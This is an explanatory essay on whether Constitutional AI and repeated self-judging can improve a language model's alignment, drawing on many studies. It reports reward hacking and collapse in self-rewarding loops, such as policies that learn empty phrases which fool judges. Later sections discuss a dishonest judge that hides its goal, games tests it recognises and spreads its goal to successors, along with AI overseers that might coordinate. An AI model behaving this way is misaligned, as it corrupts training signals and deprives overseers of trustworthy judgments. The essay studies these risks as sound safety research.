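The first premise rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that processing data cannot add to the information they contain about the world. In the blog post *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*, Scott Alexander (2023) asked whether Constitutional AI was like perpetual motion, as if an AI could learn ethics by writing an ethics textbook and then reading it.

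In Constitutional AI, the model judges itself with outside help, since people wrote the principles, the worked examples and many of the prompts. But this input contains too little information to explain all of the improvement. For example, a principle of choosing the less harmful answer doesn't specify which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, so the model has to supply that knowledge.

The second premise is the weaker one. Solving a Sudoku adds no information, because the puzzle already determines the solution, but the solution is still useful. A model may likewise contain information that has little effect on what it writes. The helpful-only model of 2022 explained how to shoplift, then criticized its own advice when prompted to identify what was harmful about it.

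Alexander answered the objection by arguing that GPT-4 could write a decent sermon against lying and still give false answers. On this view, Constitutional AI connects a model's intellectual knowledge of ethics to whatever motivates its behaviour. Alexander compared this to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to challenge thoughts such as "everyone hates me" with reasoning they were already capable of.

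The method needs a judge that honestly reports what it can recognise. Alexander argued that an AI that already had a goal to protect would not cooperate. Asked to make its answer more ethical, it might refuse, say the answer was already ethical, or change it in a way that left the goal intact. He thought the language models of 2023 could be honest judges because they had hardly any goals of their own.

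"Motivation" is a metaphor here, and it does not explain why a model fails to use the knowledge when it writes, or how much the model can improve by using it. Researchers have since proposed more precise explanations.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea that models judge better than they write into something measurable. A model answers a question many times, a verifier scores the answers, and the scores decide how much weight each answer gets. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

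gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the verifier, û_g stands for the verifier's scores, and w is the rule that turns scores into weights. J is average quality, which the researchers measure against an answer key that the models do not see. When a model judges itself, f and g are the same model.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and, as a verifier, the model approves 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Two thirds of the approved answers are then right, compared with half of all the answers, a gap of about 17 percentage points. If the model approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many answers it checked.

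Training can turn this gap into a better model only if the answers vary in quality, because selecting among equally good answers gains nothing. The verifier's scores must also carry some information about quality. Finally, the newly trained model must closely match the selected answers, since any shortfall reduces the improvement.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, almost no judging method gave the smallest models a positive gap, even though they got some answers right. Among larger models, the relative gap (the gap as a share of the room left for improvement) grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, for at least some judging methods. Judging was more reliable when the model wrote out its reasoning and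 then gave a score than when the researchers used the probability it assigned to the word "Correct". The basic feedback model of 2022 used a method closer to the less reliable one.

The gap also depended on the task. On 3,610 factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent correctly, and selecting among its own answers raised this by less than one percentage point. A model that has not learned a fact is no better at recognising it than at recalling it. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from checking their own answers, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Selection raised the largest Qwen-2 model's score from 9 to 26 percent. Song and colleagues suspected that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to check a grid and had seen little Sudoku checking in pretraining.

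The gap grew when the researchers kept the answers the same and used a more capable verifier. It shrank when they kept the verifier and used a more capable model to write the answers, because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. A small model checking a larger one, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with, did not reliably give a positive gap.

Two of the models improved by more than their gap because training also taught them to use the benchmark's answer format, so some of their improvement didn't come from judgment. A similar problem occurs in experiments with human raters, where a policy can win comparisons through the tone or length of its responses.

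The gap is also a useful measure for harmlessness if people's ratings can serve as the correct answers. But the usual explanation for the gap, that checking is easier than solving, fits harmlessness badly. The helpful-only model first gave tips on stealing, but it could suggest a food bank when prompted, so a lack of skill does not explain its first answer.

### Sharpening

A model might also fail to write its best answers because of how it generates text. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that training a model on its own output cannot give it information it lacks. They argue that such training extracts "hidden knowledge", which the model already has but needs a lot of computation to use.

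In the simplest case, the hidden knowledge is the complete answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Models write one token at a time, so they can miss it. Suppose a model starts its solution to a mathematics problem with "The answer is" 60 percent of the time and with "Let x be" 40 percent of the time. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after the first opening and 0.9 after the second. The most likely complete solution therefore starts with "Let x be" and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the best solution that starts with "The answer is". A program that always picks the most likely next step will start with "The answer is" and miss the most likely solution. Finding the most likely of all possible answers can be extremely hard, even though it is easy to calculate the probability of any given answer.

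Sharpening means training the model to give such answers more readily. One way is to sample many answers, keep the one with the highest score, and finetune the model on it. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, which leads to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If the score is the logarithm of the old probability, this raises the old probability to the power 1 + 1/β. With β at 0.5, the power is 3, so an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 27 times as likely.

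Huang and colleagues tested the finetuning version on four model-task pairings that had looked promising. They drew 50 answers per question and trained the model on the likeliest. Accuracy rose in all four pairings, compared with the original model choosing the likeliest token at each step. The relative gains ranged from about 2 percent to about 19 percent, with the largest for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini on competition mathematics. Picking the likeliest of many samples without training sometimes made results worse. Some models were too weak for their confidence to be a good guide to correctness, and in other cases the rule favoured short answers that left out the reasoning.

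The good answer also has to appear among the samples. If the model writes it once in 50 attempts on average, 50 samples will include it about 64 percent of the time, but if the model writes it once in a billion attempts, selection has almost no chance of finding it. Huang and colleagues call how likely the model is to produce good answers its coverage, and they prove that any method limited to sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs more samples as coverage gets worse. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit in theory, if the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

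The simplest kind of sharpening would probably have done harm if applied to the helpful-only model. The model's most likely replies to questions about theft were presumably practical, and it would have learned to give them more consistently. Constitutional AI needs a different score. Huang and colleagues point out that the score can be the verdict a model gives when prompted to act as a judge, though they did not test this. With a constitution, training favours the answers the model would choose under the principles, which may be quite different from the ones it would write first.

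Newer experiments show that improvement depends heavily on the score being right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied training on problems with definite answers, using rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. It argues that all such methods sharpen the model's initial preferences and discover no new knowledge. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent, a majority vote rewards the wrong answer, and training makes it more common. In the experiments, performance rose at first and later fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended largely on the starting model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly states that rewarding confidence works only if the starting model already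 produces good solutions reasonably often and tends to be more confident when it is correct.

The results of He and colleagues apply to Constitutional AI only by analogy, because their study left out methods in which a model judges open-ended answers. Still, a feedback model that is confidently wrong about some kind of harm should have a similar effect, and the error would be harder to detect because there is no answer key to check its judgments against.

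### The latent value hypothesis

Young offers an explanation specific to values, where nobody can look up the correct answer. Young hypothesizes that a model encodes people's values in its internal activity during pretraining, when it reads a great deal about what they consider harmful. But these values hardly influence what the model writes, because most of the text it learns to predict has little to do with them. A constitution gets the model to apply the values when it judges, and training on those judgments makes them influence its writing too.

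Young describes this with a linear model. A vector h, a list of numbers, represents the model's internal state for a particular prompt and answer. Three further vectors are directions in the same space: v* is the direction of true safety, w is the direction that the model favours when it writes, and v_c is the direction that the constitution activates when the model judges. A product such as h·v* multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, so it is large when h extends far in the direction of v*. The model then assumes:

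- safety of an answer = h·v* + noise
- log-probability of writing it = h·w + a constant
- score under the constitution = h·v_c

The difference between two scores gives the probability that the judge prefers one answer to the other, by the same formula as for a preference model. The reinforcement learning formula above multiplies each old probability by e^(score/β). Taking logarithms gives

new log-probability = h·(w + λv_c) + a new constant, with λ = 1/β

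Training therefore shifts the writing direction from w to w + λv_c, and a weaker drift penalty produces a larger shift. For a small shift, the average safety of the answers changes by about λ(Σv_c)·v*, where Σ describes how the vectors h vary across the answers the model currently writes. If these vectors vary equally in all directions, the model becomes safer exactly when v_c·v* is positive, meaning the constitution points at least slightly towards true safety.

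Under the theorem, even a poor constitution makes a model a little safer as long as the constitution's direction is less than 90 degrees from v*. Young's abstract suggests a stricter condition, that training helps when this direction matches true values better than the model's default direction does.

Young illustrates the shift in two dimensions. True safety is v* = (1, 0), and the model's writing direction is w = (0.1, 0.995), which is nearly perpendicular to it. A good constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction w + λv_c is (1.05, 1.305). A hostile constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) would give (−0.7, 1.595), which points away from safety.

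Suppose the model can give only two answers to the shoplifting question, a harmless one at (1, 0) and a harmful one at (−1, 0). Before training, the harmless answer's log-probability is 0.2 higher, so the model gives that answer 55 percent of the time. Training with the good constitution increases the difference to 2.1 and the share to 89 percent. Training with the hostile one instead lowers the share from 55 to 20 percent. The model has the same information about harm in all three cases, because the vectors for the two answers do not change.

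Young argues that hostile directions of this kind exist because pretraining also includes text that endorses manipulation or violence. A constitution can activate one without looking malicious. One of Young's examples is an emphasis on not being preachy, which might happen to favour less safe answers. Bai and colleagues had revised some of their principles to make the model less preachy.

### A ceiling on what judgments can elicit

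The linear model also limits how much training can achieve. The noise term stands for aspects of safety that the model's internal state does not capture. Young defines encoding quality, ρ, as the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model could read off with a perfect constitution. If σ_S is the standard deviation of true safety across answers, the shortfall from the best achievable result is at least

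(1 − ρ)σ_S / √π

The proof uses a choice between two independent answers whose safety follows a bell curve. A judge who could see true safety would pick an answer that averages σ_S/√π above the mean. A judge who sees only the encoded part would average ρ times that. With ρ = 0.8 and σ_S = 1, the two averages are about 0.56 and 0.45, so the loss is at least about 0.11. The second judge would pick the safer answer roughly 80 percent of the time.

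The number of comparisons does not appear in the formula, so if Young is right, collecting ten times as many labels from the same feedback model would not raise the ceiling, but using a model with better representations would. Values that pretraining barely covers, such as norms that emerged later, would have to come from people.

Young proves the result for a single choice between two answers and says only that "standard arguments" extend it to a trained policy. Young also cautions in an appendix that even if a model encoded values perfectly, there might be no wording that makes it apply them correctly.

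That second limit exposes the weakest part of the theory. To explain why a model should judge better than it writes, Young assumes that the constitution is designed to address values directly, so v_c nearly coincides with v*. This assumes what a theory of Constitutional AI has to explain, which is whether a written principle leads a model to judge by true values. Young acknowledges that the theory cannot predict from a constitution's text which direction it will activate, and that the direction might reflect a proxy that merely satisfies the prompt.

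The single direction v* is another strong simplification. It works for qualities where more is always better. Young shows that when a quality has an optimal amount, no fixed direction improves every answer. Concern about harm is one such quality, as Bai and colleagues found with their overtrained policies.

Young reports no new experiments but cites earlier ones that fit the hypothesis. In one, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction was already in the pretrained versions. This is good evidence that pretraining can produce a direction related to harm, but it does not show that a constitution activates it.

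*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, October 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They then measured how training on each of 49 values changed a model's adherence to the others, using scenarios in which two values conflict. Before training, they also tried to predict these side effects in several ways, including by comparing the models' internal activity when responses supported a value with their activity when responses opposed it. This comparison gives each value a direction.

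Predictions from internal activity had a correlation of up to 0.45 with what happened, compared with 0.05 for predictions from the similarity of the values' written descriptions. The directions were also related to one another in similar ways in all four models. These results support the part of Young's hypothesis about how models encode values, because the directions existed before the training whose effects they predicted. But two values whose descriptions seem unrelated can still change together in training, so developers cannot predict what a principle will change from a constitution's text alone. Liu and colleagues also did not have the models judge their own answers, so they tested only parts of the hypothesis.

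### A judge no larger than the policy

The experiments by Lee and colleagues come closer to isolating self-improvement. In their main comparison, the model that supplied the labels was much larger than the policy, so the policy could have been learning from a more capable model. They therefore repeated the summarisation experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, the smallest version of PaLM 2. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the large model supplied the labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

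The model in this experiment was not quite judging itself, because the labeller had been trained to follow instructions in general, while the policy had been finetuned to summarise Reddit posts. Each might have been able to do things the other could not. A further experiment on helpful dialogue removed this difference by starting the policy from the same model that did the judging. For each reply, the judge assigned probabilities to the scores from 1 to 10, and the average score, weighted by these probabilities, was used directly as the reward, without a preference model. People preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66 percent of the time.

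That result is hard to reconcile with the perpetual-motion argument. The model improved by human standards even though only the prompts and the rating instructions came from outside. Reinforcement learning tended to produce longer replies, which may have contributed to the improvement, but Lee and colleagues found that their main policies still beat the baseline after they corrected for length.

The small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of pairs of summaries, compared with 73.8 percent for a medium-sized model and 78.0 percent for the large one. Its policy may have done so well because a preference model trained on many labels averages out random mistakes. When the small model scored summaries directly, with no preference model, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggested that the preference model loses some of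 the judge's information and becomes outdated as the policy changes.

Larger models' labels agreed more often with people's, which Young cites as evidence that larger models raise the ceiling. But agreement measures only the labels, and the policies trained on labels from the smallest and largest models hardly differed. Either the summarisation task was too easy for the ceiling to matter, or a labeller's agreement with people is a poor guide to what a policy can learn from its labels.

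### A critic stronger than the teacher

Other reported gains from AI feedback have a simpler explanation. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that developers of open models often finetuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, the teacher, and then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4, the critic. The second step improved the model, but perhaps only because it was the first step to use GPT-4.

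To find out, the researchers finetuned several open models on answers from GPT-4 instead, using the same questions and no preferences. These models did at least as well as those that had gone through both steps. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, training on its preferences added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude. The test favored AI feedback, because the critic also did the final scoring and each pair it compared included an answer from the teacher.

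Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. A critic that compares only the student's own choices can make the better ones more common, but the student seldom tries anything as good as the teacher's usual choices. Because of this coverage problem, copying the teacher works better.

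They also swapped the data, training Mistral 7B on preferences between answers that Llama 7B had written, and Llama on preferences between Mistral's answers. Mistral won 68.5 percent of its comparisons against an older model after training on Llama's answers and 71.1 percent after training on its own. Llama stayed below 50 percent in both cases. Each model's gain depended much more on its own pretraining than on whose answers the critic had compared, as one would expect if feedback mainly brings out abilities the model already has.

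The finding about stronger critics does not apply to experiments without one, such as Lee and colleagues' dialogue test or the 2022 experiments. A stronger critic is also not always better. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a model with 125 million parameters, specialised for labelling, sometimes gave more useful feedback than GPT-4 for training a model ten times its own size. Sharma and colleagues claimed only that replacing people with AI in the RLHF procedure can be a poor way to use a strong model. They expected AI feedback to be promising when the policy produces some good answers and the critic can recognise them.

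### Elicited knowledge and new ability

For harmlessness, the evidence favours elicitation. The starting models could already criticise harmful answers and write better ones on request, and a model can improve using its own judgment, without a stronger critic. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly describe RLAIF as a way to make a model's behaviour consistent with its own evaluations. They argue that training for consistency constrains a model to behaviours it can already produce and need not teach it new ones.

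Making a model's behaviour consistent with its own judgement can make it safer, because it then uses its ability to recognise harm reliably rather than only when prompted. But consistency can also preserve a fault. A model could satisfy its own judge by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

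Elicitation and new ability overlap, because extra computation can turn information a model already holds into skills it did not have. The permutation model X gained an ability once it could give a fifth power directly, even though H's rule and some lookups had determined every answer it learned from. Similarly, if a model learned to solve Sudoku puzzles at the rate it had previously reached only by filtering its attempts, most people would say it had become better at Sudoku.

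In the permutation task, though, the computation reached answers that X could not yet give alone. A feedback model chooses between answers the policy already writes, and it can favour only qualities it already recognises. Large models can recognise most ordinary harms, so this feedback may be enough to make them harmless in everyday conversation.

Eliciting judgment that a model already has is not enough for tasks that people cannot judge. Suppose a feedback model were given a principle to choose the transit design that would serve the city better. The principle would elicit some blend of the many opinions about public transport that the model has read. If neither those opinions nor the model's own quick assessment is enough to determine which of two complex designs is better, there is no sound judgment for the principle to elicit, just as the models in Song and colleagues' tests could not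 pick out facts they had never learned. Amplification was meant to build that judgment from smaller ones that copies of the model could make.

He and colleagues found early signs that models can get past the limits of their own confidence on tasks where they can check answers with a separate, easier procedure. Nobody has such a procedure for transit designs. It would also be hard to find out whether the principle was working, because testing whether v_c points towards v* requires someone who can tell a good design from a bad one.

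## What happens when self-supervision is repeated

One round of self-judgment can bring out only what the model already recognises. In amplification, repetition should raise that limit, but each improved model is shaped by earlier judgments and may repeat their mistakes in its own. The outcome therefore depends largely on the two conditions that the 2022 experiments did not test: repetition, meaning that a model that gets better at answering also gets better at judging, and preservation, meaning that faults do not build up over successive rounds.

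Repeated self-supervision is now a practical matter for Constitutional AI, because Claude models help supervise the training of Claude models. Experiments with smaller models give some idea of what to expect.

### Fixed, live and anchored judges

Let π_t be the policy after t rounds and J_t the judge that supplies its labels. Every round has the same form:

π_(t+1) = the result of training π_t on J_t's judgments of answers that π_t wrote

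The arrangements differ in where J_t comes from.

A fixed judge is the same model in every round, like the feedback model of 2022. Its standards cannot drift, but the policy gets more chances each round to find answers that the judge wrongly rates highly. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which a teacher model scored a student model's answers. Faulty answers were rare at first, but the teacher scored them highly, and training made them more common until the student collapsed.

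A live judge is the current policy itself, so the judging changes whenever the policy does. This comes closest to amplification. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists related methods that train a rubric writer alongside the policy, or alternate between training the rubric writer and the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the purest case, a loop with no outside input. An answer's reward is the log of the probability the current model assigns to it, so training reinforces answers the model already rates as likely.

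An anchored judge also changes, but it learns partly from evidence that the policy did not produce, such as test results for a program or new human judgments. In the 2018 design, H's continuing decisions anchored H'.

### Two early experiments, round by round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of a live judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They finetuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, keeping only scoring examples that agreed with human rankings. In each self-judged round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times, on a scale up to five points. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a comparison. They then trained the model on about 4,000 comparisons in one round and 7,000 in the next, using direct preference optimisation, which doesn't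 need a separate preference model.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) built on this with Llama 3 8B and tried to improve the judging as well. In a third role, as meta-judge, the model compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and picked the more accurate one. Those choices trained the judge in the first two of four rounds.

In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, over 805 prompts. Agreement is how often the model ranked a pair of answers the same way people did. The win rates for Llama 3 are corrected for answer length, so only changes within a column are comparable.

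| Self-judged rounds completed | Llama 2 70B: win rate | Llama 2 70B: agreement with people | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | – | – | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | – | – | 39.4% | 63.0% |

The answers improved in every round, but the judging hardly did, which falls short of the repetition condition. For Llama 2, the human-based scoring examples raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent before any self-judging began. The two self-judged rounds added three points, and much of that gain could be chance because the test set had only 541 examples. Llama 3's agreement fell, rose and ended where it had started, while its win rate climbed by 14 points.

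Some of the improvement in the answers is also doubtful, because Llama 2's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds and AI judges tend to favour long answers. But Yuan and colleagues found the same upward trend when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They also reported smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

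*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controlled for length by choosing the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner. It also tested plain self-rewarding, which has no meta-judge, with the same control. The win rates over four rounds were 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5 percent, so the last round added almost nothing.

The meta-judge helped, but it soon developed its own bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it picked the higher one 63 percent of the time at first and 98 percent of the time after one round of training. Higher scores aren't inherently more accurate, but the judge learned to give them. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a very good one. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one it read first 48 percent of the time before that training and 88 percent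 of the time after it. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

### Longer runs

Four rounds are few compared with reinforcement learning, where a model can produce new labels at every step, so a live judge may go through hundreds or thousands of small rounds. Most experiments of this kind use mathematics problems because researchers can measure true accuracy against an answer key that the model never sees.

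In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that gave the most common final answer. On two of three training sets, the model's best performance roughly matched that of a model trained with the answer key. On the third, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earned the maximum reward because the reward measured only agreement among the attempts.

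A rule derived by He and colleagues shows how quickly such a reward can entrench a mistake. If the most common answer stays the same, a full round of training multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), where β is again the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45 percent of the time, more often than any other, and each round doubles that answer's odds. After five rounds, the model gives it 96 percent of the time.

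He and colleagues tuned the training settings for five kinds of reward to try to prevent collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, apparently because the model changed too little overall for the damage to spread. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only one model, already specialised in mathematics, held up under prolonged training on majority votes. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed on mathematics under confidence-based rewards also got worse at programming and general knowledge, although models trained on majority votes did not.

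A feedback model that applies a principle at least takes the content of an answer into account, which a vote count does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a method closer to this kind of feedback. A judge model received a solution to a school mathematics problem, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". When a 4-billion-parameter model served as its own live judge, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly matching the result of training with the answer key.

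When they continued the training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The stock reassurances of the overtrained 2022 policies were a milder case of the same over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score after the score stops reflecting quality.

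Keeping the judge fixed made little difference in the shorter runs, and accuracy also peaked and then began to fall with two of the fixed judges from other model families. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges, one live and three fixed. This made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found wording that most of the judges accepted.

### Bringing in outside evidence

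Rentschler and Roberts found that putting the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of training problems worked better than adding more judges. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10 percent of the problems and fell only slightly at 1 percent. This is surprising, since a trick that fools the judge should still earn reward on the other 99 percent. They suggest that a few verified cases anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

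Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a larger version of this approach for its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own answers to open-ended requests, such as creative writing, by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics express the company's core values, some are meant to discourage reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic first learns from preference data, then keeps learning during reinforcement learning from the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Moonshot reasons that as the critic gets better at recognising correct work, it will also get better at judging answers that can't be checked.

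Of the systems discussed so far, this one comes closest to meeting the repetition condition with a live judge, because the critic improves along with the policy and outside evidence helps steer it in the right direction. But that evidence concerns correctness. Learning to spot faulty proofs may well help the critic spot false claims about tenancy law, but no test suite can teach it how firmly to refuse a request for shoplifting tips. For that, it still depends on the rubrics and its earlier training.

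Developers can also build the outside check into the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environments in which AI agents work. The paper lists self-praise in the model's output among the ways the model gamed its judge. As part of the remedy, a fraction of the reward came from a program that checks exact correctness, so the judge's biases could not affect that fraction.

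For harmlessness, the natural way to keep a repeated process from drifting is to keep adding new human verdicts. Rechecking 1 percent of the labels once would barely change the error rate, but the mathematics experiments suggest that a small, steady supply of new verdicts might help much more when the process is repeated. This would work only for harms that people judge well.

### Faults that pass between related models

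A policy can acquire a judge's faults without exploiting the judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models rating summaries tended to score their own higher than others that people considered equally good. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own text from that of people and other models 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the bias increased along with that ability.

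In a self-judging loop, both answers usually come from the same policy, so the judge cannot favour one just because it wrote that answer. It may still favour the more typical answer, which would make the policy's writing more uniform over many rounds. A judge's bias towards its own writing matters more when a developer uses the same judge to compare the new policy with other models, because the judge will overrate the policy.

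Using a different model as the judge does not necessarily remove the bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias, in which a larger model acting as judge favoured small models trained on its text. The paper uses the term whenever the judge is the same model as the one that wrote the training data, is descended from it or belongs to the same family. The judges were not good at recognising the writing of the models trained on their text, so the bias would be hard to detect by asking them. If one generation of a model writes the training data for the next and then grades the result, a high grade is weak evidence that the training worked.

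A trait can also pass from one model to another through data unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and finetuned a second copy of the original model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before finetuning. A tendency to give harmful answers passed on in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models.

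This bears directly on critique and revision, where a model learns from hundreds of thousands of answers written by a closely related model. Even if every answer were checked and found harmless, the data could still carry an unwanted trait. The comparison stage gives such a trait less opportunity to spread, because the feedback model contributes only a probability for each pair of answers. Cloud and colleagues' main experiments used text that a model had written, not its judgments of text, so they do not establish how much of a trait these probabilities could transmit.

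### Ten rounds at 95 percent

A simple model of repeated self-supervision assumes that every round loses the same share of alignment and that the losses are independent of one another. Neither assumption fits the experiments well. Under this model, if each round preserves 95 percent of whatever made the previous model well aligned, about 60 percent (0.95^10) is left after ten rounds and about 36 percent after twenty.

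If errors were independent, training would cancel many of them out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared how different labels change a model's parameters in a single training step. When they flipped 30 percent of the correct labels at random, the step still went in the right direction. In their analysis, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the expected step by 1 − 2ε, so a 30 percent error rate leaves a step 40 percent as large. But when they flipped the same share by a single rule, labeling the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, the step no longer went in the right direction.

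The difference comes from how errors add up. A hundred errors of equal size in random directions add up to about ten times the size of one error, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times its size. A judge that often makes random errors can therefore do less harm than one that rarely makes errors but always makes them in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues found that the mistakes of majority voting were close to random across problems, which helps explain why it works so well at first. Training with the answer key still did better in the end. In their tests, a reward model that favours a certain kind of answer on every prompt did measurably worse. A feedback model that applies a few principles to every comparison is probably more like that reward model than a majority vote.

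Losses can also grow from round to round. Suppose a model loses 1 percent in the first round, and the loss then grows by half each time because a worse model is also a worse judge. After three rounds, 95 percent remains, compared with 86 percent if every round loses 5 percent. After ten rounds, only 27 percent remains, compared with 60 percent. In a short experiment, the process with growing losses would look safer than the one with constant losses. The collapses in mathematics followed the same pattern, with hundreds of good steps before a sudden fall.

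Repair changes the result in the other direction. If each round loses 5 percent of the current level and outside evidence then restores a fifth of everything missing, the level settles at about 83 percent. The most important factor is whether anything in the loop can detect a loss that the judge shares.

### Whether a model can be better aligned than its judge

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests bootstrapping, in which each aligned generation of AI judges the next. One objection is that a new model can be no better aligned than the model that supervised it, and will probably be worse, because the supervisor's mistakes are part of the training signal and the new model tends to learn to exploit them. No developer has a fully aligned model to start from, so on this view the first supervisor is already partly misaligned and later generations will probably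 be more so.

However, a supervisor can do better than it would by answering quickly and alone if it takes more time, consults copies of itself, runs programs and looks things up. A more capable supervisor can also search more thoroughly for situations in which its successor would misbehave, and developers can then train the successor on them. Christiano's inductive argument compares the new model with a team of copies of the old model directed by a person, rather than with a single copy.

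A model can train a successor to behave better than itself as long as it can recognise better behaviour. The helpful-only model of 2022, for example, helped to train policies that were far more harmless than itself. The pessimistic view is therefore too strong as a claim about behaviour.

The view is more convincing about mistaken standards. More time will help a supervisor that overlooks a dangerous detail because it read too quickly, but if the supervisor treats a confident tone as a sign of truth, ten copies with a week to deliberate may just agree with one another, as the pooled judges did about the policy's empty phrases. Tools help where they bring in outside evidence, which is easier for a proof than for a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. In amplification, the person directing the copies was supposed to correct such standards in every round, but a process that repeats only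 the model's part has no one to do this.

### A judge with aims of its own

All of this assumes that the judge applies the principles honestly, which Alexander did not expect of an AI with a goal to protect. Repetition makes this objection more serious. An honest judge's mistakes may cancel out or stay small, but a dishonest judge could favour answers that would make its successor share its goal, and that successor would then judge the next round.

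Such a judge would also defeat some of the remedies. Developers could not rely on its explanations, and it might judge planted faults correctly if it recognised them as tests. Alexander imagined also using the method after training, with a deployed AI asking itself before every action whether the action was ethical and how to make it more so. That could catch thoughtless mistakes, but a dishonest model would answer those questions dishonestly too.

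The obvious reply is to use a separate model as the overseer, so that the policy never judges itself. Alexander grouped this idea with other proposals in which some AIs watch others. They all depend on the hope that the overseers stay aligned and that the AIs do not find a way to coordinate. He thought it was hard to predict how well this would work without knowing more about what future AIs will be like.

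The later experiments give some guidance on what "separate" would have to mean. A second copy of the policy would share its goal. An overseer from the same family might share its preferences, and could pass on hidden traits if it also wrote the training data. A model with a different origin avoids much of this, but the judges that Rentschler and Roberts pooled came from several developers and were still misled by the same phrases, without coordinating. The developer of the most capable model would also have to accept a weaker overseer or use a competitor's. Somebody would still have to establish that the overseer is honest, and relying on another model's verdict would raise the same doubt about that model.

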